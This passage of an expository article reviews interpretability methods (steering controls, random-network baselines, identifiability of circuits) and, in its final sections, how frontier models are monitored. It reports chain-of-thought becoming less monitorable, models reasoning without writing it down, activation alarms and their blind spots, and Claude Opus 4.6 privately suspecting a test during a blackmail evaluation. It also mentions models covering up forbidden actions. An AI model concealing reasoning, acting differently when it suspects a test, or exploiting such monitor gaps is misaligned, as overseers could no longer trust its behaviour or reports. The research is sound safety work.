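Wang and Veitch then trained edits for the random sets of 16 heads, which had performed so badly under simple steering. These edits were often just as effective. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as tuning the whole model, and none of the five had an especially accurate probe.

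The heads chosen using the probes kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice test, which measures the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have a special connection to what the model "knows", but they do not consider this firmly established.

### Able to control, or normally in control

As with ROME's edits to facts, a successful edit is evidence of a behaviour's location only if it would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. With five successes in 24, a successful edit to one head would still leave about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads as candidates, although with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or twice that. For sets of 16 heads, success hardly narrows the search at all.

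Random heads probably work for the same reason that Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers other than the ones tracing had identified. Every head adds to the same residual stream, so training can find an addition that later layers respond to, whatever the head usually does. Similarly, a current applied to a nerve at the elbow can make a person's fingers twitch, although the elbow isn't where the decision to move them is normally made.

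A location can control a behaviour if some change there alters the behaviour. It normally controls the behaviour if its ordinary activity helps determine when the behaviour occurs. Suppose a head usually tracks punctuation, but a trained edit to it makes a model call every poem wonderful. The head can control flattery, but recording from it would not help predict when the unedited model will flatter a user. Wang and Veitch note that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require those heads to be necessary for truthfulness, and successful editing does not establish that they are.

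### How far the objection reaches

Wang and Veitch tested one behaviour in one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and they edited only attention heads. Their single-head edits were also not fully confined to one head. Only $b$, which specifies what to add, was restricted to that head, while $a$ took input from all 32 heads in the layer. Each edit therefore had 4,096 adjustable numbers in $a$ and 128 in $b$. Adding a fixed vector to a random head might not have worked nearly as well.

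The emotion study is closer to Wang and Veitch's first experiment, in which location did seem to matter. The emotion study took its vectors from the model's activity while the model processed stories, and did not train them to produce blackmail or cheating. Training finds an optimised edit by searching for one that works, but a vector taken from natural activity could easily have had no effect or the wrong one.

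Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, show that adding a direction can have the opposite of the intended effect. They studied three newer models and five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal. In every combination of model and concept, they found attention heads whose directions detected the concept well but suppressed it when added. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

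Torop and colleagues searched for such heads deliberately, so these examples don't show how common they are. But they also devised a test for them, which checks whether steering a head makes later heads respond as if the concept were present or absent. Reversing the direction for the suspected heads improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%, so there were evidently enough of them to affect the results.

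The emotion study's correlation of 0.85 is more impressive given that good detection doesn't guarantee control in the expected direction. Wang and Veitch's results show that successful steering isn't sufficient evidence that Claude uses its emotion vectors, but they don't refute that claim. The emotion study's case depends on the match between natural activity and the effects of steering, and on how specific those effects are.

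### Controls for steering experiments

The simplest control is to add random directions of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one when steering an OLMo model's stories towards or away from events labelled "social". At one strength, the random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points, so comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would have been misleading. Relative to the random direction, adding the chosen direction raised the rate by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 17.8. But a single random direction gives only a rough idea of the effect others would have.

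*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used a stricter test. A "Paris" direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. With the layer and strength chosen on separate concepts, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed in each Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters. Setting the most selective single neurons to high values, by contrast, spoiled the output without producing the concept. (Shone and Dunlap had more success, but they also considered what each neuron adds to the stream.)

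Comparing a direction with random ones is a weak test of whether its label is right. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested four emotions in a speech model. The directions for different high-arousal emotions were almost as similar to one another as directions for the same emotion from different speakers. Only the emotion with a clearly separate direction could be steered as its label implied. Similar emotions also have similar vectors in Claude, so the effects of adding the "desperate" vector may belong to a broader group of emotions.

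A direction can also work for a reason unrelated to its label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector designed to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong. On questions the model usually got right, it would have looked like a direction for truth. The "desperate" vector doesn't seem to work this way, since it made blackmail the usual outcome in a scenario where blackmail had been uncommon.

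Researchers could address Wang and Veitch's objection most directly with an optimised control. They would train edits in other directions and layers, at the same strength, to produce as much cheating as the "desperate" vector. If many of these edits worked equally well, researchers could learn little about "desperate" in particular from the amount of cheating. The "desperate" vector would still be distinctive if it also affected blackmail and other behaviours that the edits were not trained on.

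Steering within the natural range would help to show whether the model ordinarily uses the direction. If $v$ has length one, a researcher can set the projection to a value $s$ taken from another run:

$$h'=h+(s-v\cdot h)\,v$$

For example, the "desperate" projection might be 4 after several failed tests and 1 in a run where the tests passed. Setting it to 1 after the failures, without changing anything else, would show whether the higher value contributes to cheating. This is activation patching applied to a single direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "desperate" was more active on versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail, but they had only six versions, which could also have differed in other ways.

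Subtracting a fixed vector, as in the "away from" rows of the table above, is different from removing the direction, which means setting $s$ to zero. If the projection is 1 and the researcher subtracts 5, the result is −4, which might promote composure as well as remove desperation. The fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% therefore doesn't show that natural desperation caused the original 22%. Sofroniew and colleagues note that an earlier study found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal. Hollowell proposes a similar test for the emotion vectors in Gemma, steering with each vector and using its removal as the control.

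Any of these experiments would also need to measure other behaviours, as the effect of "calm" on sycophancy shows. Tang and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a hallucination vector mainly changed refusal. If removing "desperate" stopped the cheating but also made the model worse at noticing that a test had failed, the vector might be involved in recognising failure rather than in responding to it.

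## Tests on random networks and on systems already understood

Random directions and random units are controls for single steps of a study. Researchers can also test a whole method by applying it to a system that lacks the behaviour or to one they already understand. If the method still finds a location for the behaviour in a system that lacks it, or misdescribes a system they understand, its findings in a language model are weaker evidence than they seem.

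### The dead salmon

In the best-known test of this kind, in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, reports that a standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations.

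The mistake was to test many places without correcting for the number of tests. Measurements vary at random, so a test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. That may be acceptable for one test, but a brain scan involves a separate test for every voxel.

Networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Take the earlier example of a model with 131,072 units. If none of them really responded differently to sentences and non-words, testing each one at p < 0.05 would still be expected to give

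$$131{,}072\times0.05\approx6{,}550$$

false hits. If 10,000 units passed the test in a real model, as many as two-thirds of them could be false, and the researcher would not know which.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes 0.05 / 131,072, or about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5%. In the t-test used to find language units, a unit would then need a $t$ of a little over 5 instead of about 2. The earlier example with a $t$ of 8.9 would still pass, but the one with 2.8 would not. Such a strict threshold misses many weak but real effects, so researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of hits that are false.

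Neither correction helps if a researcher takes the highest-scoring 1% of units. This rule selects about 1,311 units whatever the data look like, so the evidence has to come from a later step, such as measuring the selected units on new data or removing them.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also includes a neural-network version of the salmon experiment. Méloux and colleagues ran a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main components along which these averages varied in each layer. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

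They also trained a simple probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result probably has a different cause. Even a random network turns each word into its own list of numbers, and traces of those lists remain after the later layers and the averaging. If "awful" appears mostly in negative reviews, a probe can learn to recognise its trace. The activations then carry information about sentiment only because the words do, so the probe's success does not show that the network worked out the sentiment.

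Méloux and colleagues list similar results for most of the field's methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, can look plausible even after researchers randomise the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Even methods that intervene on the network, such as searching for circuits, can produce explanations of networks that have learned nothing. These methods may well find more in a trained network, but a plausible-looking result isn't enough to show that they have.

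#### Comparing with randomised weights

The remedy Méloux and colleagues propose is to repeat the entire analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the score for random copy $b$ out of $B$ copies, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random copies, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none matches the trained network. If seven match, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. With only 20 copies, $p$ can still fall below 0.05, but only if none matches.

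The researchers applied this test to three standard probing tasks, using 100 random copies each time.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | Much better in every layer | No significant difference in any layer |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Better throughout | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
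| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Significantly better in the final layers |

For the third task, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers that followed. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and a probe on the random layers' activations still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, so training them had added some geographic information, but most of what a probe could read was already in the embeddings.

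A result that fails this test may still be real. The sentiment probes' advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and it might have been significant with a sample larger than the experiment's 1,000 sentences. Méloux and colleagues also warn against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information comes from the embeddings and remains available, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add to it.

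The choice of null model also determines what a test can show. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have fitted any labels at all, but a probe on the random BERT would pass that test, because the words do predict sentiment. Rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons are special, but it can't test a claim about a direction, because a linear probe would find the same direction, rotated. The GPT-2 comparison in the study of 46 tasks tested whether the pattern appears in a trained model that can't do most of the tasks.

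Persona vectors would be a natural candidate for a test on a random network. If a researcher gave such a network flattering and frank replies written by another model, the difference of means would probably separate them fairly well, because the replies contain different words. But adding that direction to the random network could not make it flatter anyone, because it can't write sentences. Steering therefore provides evidence that separation alone does not.

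### When several explanations fit

An explanation can score better on the trained network than on every random network and still be only one of many that fit. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available observations allow only one answer. For example, knowing that two numbers add up to 10 isn't enough to identify them, but if we also know that the first is larger by 2, they must be 6 and 4.

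Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. In one that had learned XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logical operations in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The researchers then started from possible algorithms instead, looked for neurons that matched the steps, and found 159 perfect mappings.

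An even smaller, invented network shows how this can happen. It has inputs $x$ and $y$ and four hidden neurons:

$$a=x+y,\quad b=\max(0,\,x+y-1),\quad c=\max(0,\,x-y),\quad d=\max(0,\,y-x)$$

Its score is $\tfrac12a-b+\tfrac12c+\tfrac12d$, and it outputs 1 if the score is above ¼. The last two columns give the score when a researcher sets the other two neurons to zero.

| $x,\,y$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Score, whole network | Score, only $a$ and $b$ | Score, only $c$ and $d$ |
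|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of neurons give the right answer every time, although they have no neurons in common. Neurons $a$ and $b$ count the active inputs and cancel the result if there are two, while neurons $c$ and $d$ each respond to one input without the other. Someone who found only the first pair would have a complete, accurate circuit and could report that XOR is located in $a$ and $b$. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between the circuits, because each has two neurons.

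The common test of keeping one circuit and removing everything else can't distinguish between these explanations, but other interventions can. Suppose both inputs are 0 and a researcher sets $c$ to 1. The score rises to ½ and the network answers 1. An explanation that includes only $a$ and $b$ predicts no change, so it is wrong. Setting $a$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only $c$ and $d$. Testing each neuron in a suitable situation leaves only the explanation that the network computes XOR twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network that copies its input to two nodes, either of which is enough to produce the output.

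Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, which they call overdetermination, from underspecification. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, so researchers need more varied interventions. Self-repair is a familiar sign of overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects probes and other predictive methods. It occurs when the data are too weak for researchers to choose between candidate explanations, and it helps to allow only simple ones. If neither remedy leaves a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits, rather than just the one they happened to find with their method.

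It is hard to say how serious overdetermination is in large models. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so a circuit that uses only part of the network can fairly easily get all of them right. A language task with thousands of varied prompts would rule out many more candidates, but a large model has far more candidates to begin with, and its backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts. Nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal those pathways.

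### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is a more demanding kind of explanation. By this standard, a network carries out a particular algorithm only if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm's steps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items. The correct answer is yes if "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false, and no otherwise. For the items A, A, B, C, the first statement is true and the second is false, so the answer is no. The hypothesised algorithm evaluates each statement separately and then compares the results.

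To test this, a researcher takes the value of the first statement from another input, such as D, E, F, F, where it is false. With that value swapped in, the algorithm has two false statements for A, A, B, C and answers yes. The researcher then swaps the matching activations in the network and checks whether its answer also changes to yes. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

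This requires knowing which activations match the first statement. An alignment map $\phi$ converts a layer's activations into a new list, in which certain entries are supposed to hold each of the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those entries and converts the list back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\!\left(\text{swap}\left[\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\right]\right)$$

If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is ordinary activation patching of individual units. If $\phi$ is linear, this patches directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction allows $\phi$ to be any reversible function, however complicated.

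Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the test meaningless. With no limit on $\phi$, there is always a map that perfectly matches a network to any algorithm for the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
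4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that every input leaves a unique pattern in every layer, explains most of the result. It lets a complicated enough map act as a lookup table. Roughly speaking, the map can identify the inputs from their activations, look up the output the algorithm would give after the swap, and supply activations that make the network produce that output. The match then comes from the map rather than from how the network works. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer, transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training. They accept that the third assumption can fail in theory.

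The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but in practice it was often possible to find one. On the four-item task, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the earlier layers of a small network but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps would have concluded that the relevant variables were located in the earlier layers.

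The researchers also tried a version of the John and Mary task in the Pythia language models. Only the larger models they tested had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps also matched a simple algorithm to the smaller models, and to models with random weights, where the accuracy reached 100%. These models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the experiments covered cases that the theorem doesn't.

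Some results make this problem less serious. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low, so the maps had learned about particular names rather than the structure of the sentence. Testing on suitably different inputs can expose some false matches. The accuracy of linear maps also followed the actual performance of the 410-million-parameter model fairly closely, and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training. One of the algorithms for the four-item task never matched much better than chance, even with non-linear maps, though they suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.

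The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, so it doesn't undermine patching a whole head or a single direction. But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store information along directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption based on evidence from the 410-million-parameter model, but say that they can't justify it formally. They advise deciding case by case.

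### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Random networks can reveal false findings, but researchers need a system they already understand to test whether a method gives the right answer when there is one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers know what all its parts do. An exact simulation let the researchers record and change each of its 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

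In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. A few hundred more mattered for only one or two of the games. A researcher following the logic of a lesion study would conclude that some of these were specific to Donkey Kong.

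Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits that any game might use, such as ones that add two numbers. A transistor could seem specific to Donkey Kong because, for example, only that game happened to need a certain operation while starting up. Removing it would stop the game, so it is causally relevant, but its role is not specific to Donkey Kong. Testing more games would probably have shortened the list of transistors that seemed specific to one game.

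Recording was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to certain levels of brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to certain edges. But none of the five transistors they show was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the apparent responses to brightness reflected differences between stages of the game.

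Other methods gave partly correct results. The researchers averaged the activity within each of several regions of the chip, as fMRI does in a brain, and used a statistical method to infer which regions influenced which. This method correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, where the chip builds up results, but it missed an obvious influence in the other direction. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors, found components that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information.

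A microprocessor differs from a neural network in a way that favours Jonas and Kording's argument. It reads its instructions from memory, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are mostly in the games' programs, and no part of the chip could have been specialised for either game. A language model's learned abilities are in its weights, so it is more plausible that some parts specialise in grammar or arithmetic. Jonas and Kording also think the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had performed one operation repeatedly. Their experiment is therefore a poor guide to how specialised a language model is, but it shows that a lesion can be precise, repeatable and specific to one behaviour without revealing what the damaged part does.

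### A model with modules built in

The opposite test is to build a model with specialised parts and check whether removing them has the expected effects. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, did this with a model called MiCRo. They copied every layer of an existing language model four times and named the copies after functions of networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each layer has a router, as in other mixture-of-experts models, and it sends each token to one of the four copies.

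The experts started as identical copies, with nothing to make each one specialise as its name suggests, so the researchers trained them in three stages. They first used 3,055 worked examples in which another AI model had assigned each sentence to one of the experts, and trained each expert on its own sentences. Next they trained only the routers, to choose which expert to use. Finally they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts mostly kept their specialities, although nothing in the last stage required it.

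Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert improved them slightly. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark, as expected, since all the questions are in words. On broader benchmarks, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. Ablation can therefore detect specialised parts when a model has them. This makes the weak or negative results in ordinary models more informative, although a whole expert is much easier to find than a few scattered neurons.

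MiCRo also allowed a rare check of the brain-scanning tests described earlier, because AlKhamissi and colleagues knew where the specialised units were supposed to be. In two Llama-based versions of the model, they looked at which experts contained the most selective 10% of units.

- The test that contrasts hard and easy problems mostly picked out units in the logic expert, as intended.
- The language test favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones.
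- The test for reasoning about other people's beliefs was the least successful at picking out the social expert, though it did better in the larger model. The small number of stories may again be partly to blame.

Some of these mismatches may come from the experts rather than the tests. The experts are named for what their designers intended them to do, and the last stage of training could have moved some language processing into the world expert. But in an ordinary model, nobody would have had a reason to suspect a mismatch.

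Experts that arise in ordinary training seem to be less distinct. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. The study fixed its plan before the test, including how it would group the experts into families. It found that the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" under a causal test, as its title puts it. Evidently, the tokens an expert receives can make it look specialised even when the model doesn't depend on it in that specialised way.

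### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic reply to the problem of identifiability is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one that fits. If an account of how a model produces flattery correctly predicts the effects of new changes to the model, an engineer can rely on it for that purpose, even if a different account predicts the same effects.

Méloux and colleagues accept much of this. They treat an explanation $e$ as a simplified model of the network, and judge it by its average error on a chosen set of questions:

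$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\!\left(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q)\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "What will the model answer if this head is set to zero?", $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far that prediction is from what the network does. The distribution $\mu$ specifies how much each question matters.

The choice of questions can decide the result. For example, the claim that XOR is located in neurons $a$ and $b$ of the invented network implies that removing $c$ and $d$ will change nothing, which is correct. It also implies that removing $a$ and $b$ will stop the network from computing XOR, which is wrong, because $c$ and $d$ are enough. A researcher who asked only the first question would give the explanation a perfect score, but one who asked both would find it wrong half the time. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers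 to state which questions they used, though they don't insist on a particular set. They add that a test of usefulness still needs a null model, because a random network might do just as well.

Anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim to have found the only location of a behaviour. That hardly matters for some purposes, such as making a model less flattering, where an engineer can use any direction that works reliably without serious side effects, even if the model has others. It matters much more for monitoring, because a monitor on one pathway can miss flattery produced by another. It also matters for removal, because deleting one pathway may leave an equally effective one in place.

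The pragmatic view also gives less confidence about new situations. Two explanations can make the same predictions for every intervention tried so far and different predictions for the next one. Someone who believes that the network has one true algorithm has a reason to look for an experiment that shows which explanation is correct. A strict pragmatist has no such reason until one of them makes a wrong prediction, which may be too late if the model is already deployed.

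## Watching and investigating frontier models

A deployed model constantly receives inputs that nobody has tested, so developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, want to keep reading activations after the experiments end. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separates three jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A reading that reliably accompanies the behaviour may be enough for monitoring, but an investigator needs to know what caused an incident to prevent another.

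### Reasoning that models don't write down

Monitoring today mostly means reading text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a system writes out before it answers. This works less well if the text leaves out important steps.

AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they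 had expected. A reviewer can no longer assume that a harmless-looking transcript contains all the reasoning that mattered, although a model that skips the working isn't necessarily concealing anything.

Anthropic's interpretability team gives the same reason for its change of priorities. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other main reason is a growing number of incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes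 as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

### What a live alarm involves

To build an alarm, a developer has to choose a signal, a layer, which tokens to read it at, and a threshold. The signal could be the projection onto a persona vector, the output of a probe or the activation of a single neuron. All of these take little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. The signal has to track the intended behaviour at the chosen layer. In the early layers of one Qwen model, for example, a direction for agreeing with false claims was almost identical to the direction for agreeing with true ones.

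The developer then runs the model on ordinary conversations and sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. The choice of tokens makes this harder than it sounds. Suppose only 0.1% of harmless tokens exceed the threshold, and the alarm goes off if any token in a reply does. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.63$$

if the errors are independent. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar activations, so false alarms would come in clusters and fewer replies would have one, but the rate would probably still be far too high. To bring it down to 1% of replies under the same assumption, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded it.

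Averaging the signal over the whole reply avoids this problem but can hide a brief event. If the signal is 5 points above normal for 20 tokens out of 1,000, the average rises by only 0.1 points.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 alarms per million harmless replies. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review. A second automated check might easily handle 10,000 replies a day, but people could not keep reading that many for long.

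### Detecting a problem and repairing it

A neurologist can often tell from a scalp EEG that a patient is having a seizure, which is enough to call for help, even when the signal is too blurred to show where the seizure began. A surgeon who plans to remove the tissue where the seizures start needs to know its location, because removing the wrong tissue would do permanent harm.

An alarm for a language model can likewise rely on a signal that only correlates with the behaviour. Suppose a direction tracks how anxious a user sounds, and the model mostly flatters anxious users. Activity along the direction could usefully warn of flattery, but removing the direction might leave the flattery intact and make the model worse at noticing distress. Using the direction for a repair requires evidence that changing it changes the flattery and doesn't damage much else. The emotion vectors in Claude come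 closer to meeting this standard than most signals because Anthropic also used them to steer the model.

A component can also be useful for changing a behaviour without being useful for detecting it. Wang and Veitch found that edits trained for randomly chosen attention heads could make a model more truthful, although their probes gave no reason to use those heads as detectors. Developers should therefore test each use separately. They should also retest detectors from time to time, because a reading can stop tracking a behaviour after further training or under pressure.

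### Turning activations into sentences

Alarms like these have to be built for a specific target, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a few short passages about whatever an activation contains.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives one activation from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the error

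$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, and AV and AR are the two modules. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The ones in the study reached 60–80%.

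This goal doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Some early runs without the initial training had produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that much heavier training could eventually garble the text too.

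#### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One test was a version of the blackmail scenario used in the emotion study. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

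To measure how common this was, the researchers took activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, at 50 random tokens of each transcript. Another model judged whether the description of each activation referred to being tested, and a transcript counted as positive if at least one description did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of runs were positive in a test about destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion there. The rate was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

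The researchers also used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude's coding tool for comparison. Two were positive, and they took this 4% as a rough false alarm rate. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so a benchmark result only slightly above 5% may not indicate a difference from ordinary use. Both false alarms came from conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can pick up discussion of tests rather than suspicion of being tested.

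The measure can also miss suspicion that the model expresses. On the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than a simple reading of the model's written reasoning did. Sampling explains part of this difference. If the model voices its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, 50 random tokens have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. But the descriptions at tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it, so reading every token might not have solved the problem.

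#### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed as expected. First, they compared tests with ordinary use. Next, they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

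The steering check is not fully independent, because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA could have been describing the vector itself. The rewritten prompts provide better evidence because they changed only the input, although they also removed the exam format, which the NLA might have detected directly. Together the checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not reading a score of 20% as a 20% chance that the model suspects a test, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against.

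They also edited descriptions to test cause and effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. The model's rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. Replacing the original activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan matters more at a different layer or is spread over several tokens.

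#### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. One from the couplet experiment included a supposed quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that appears nowhere in the prompt. Errors like this are easy to catch by checking the text, but an error about the model's reasoning could sound just as convincing and there would be nothing to check it against. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

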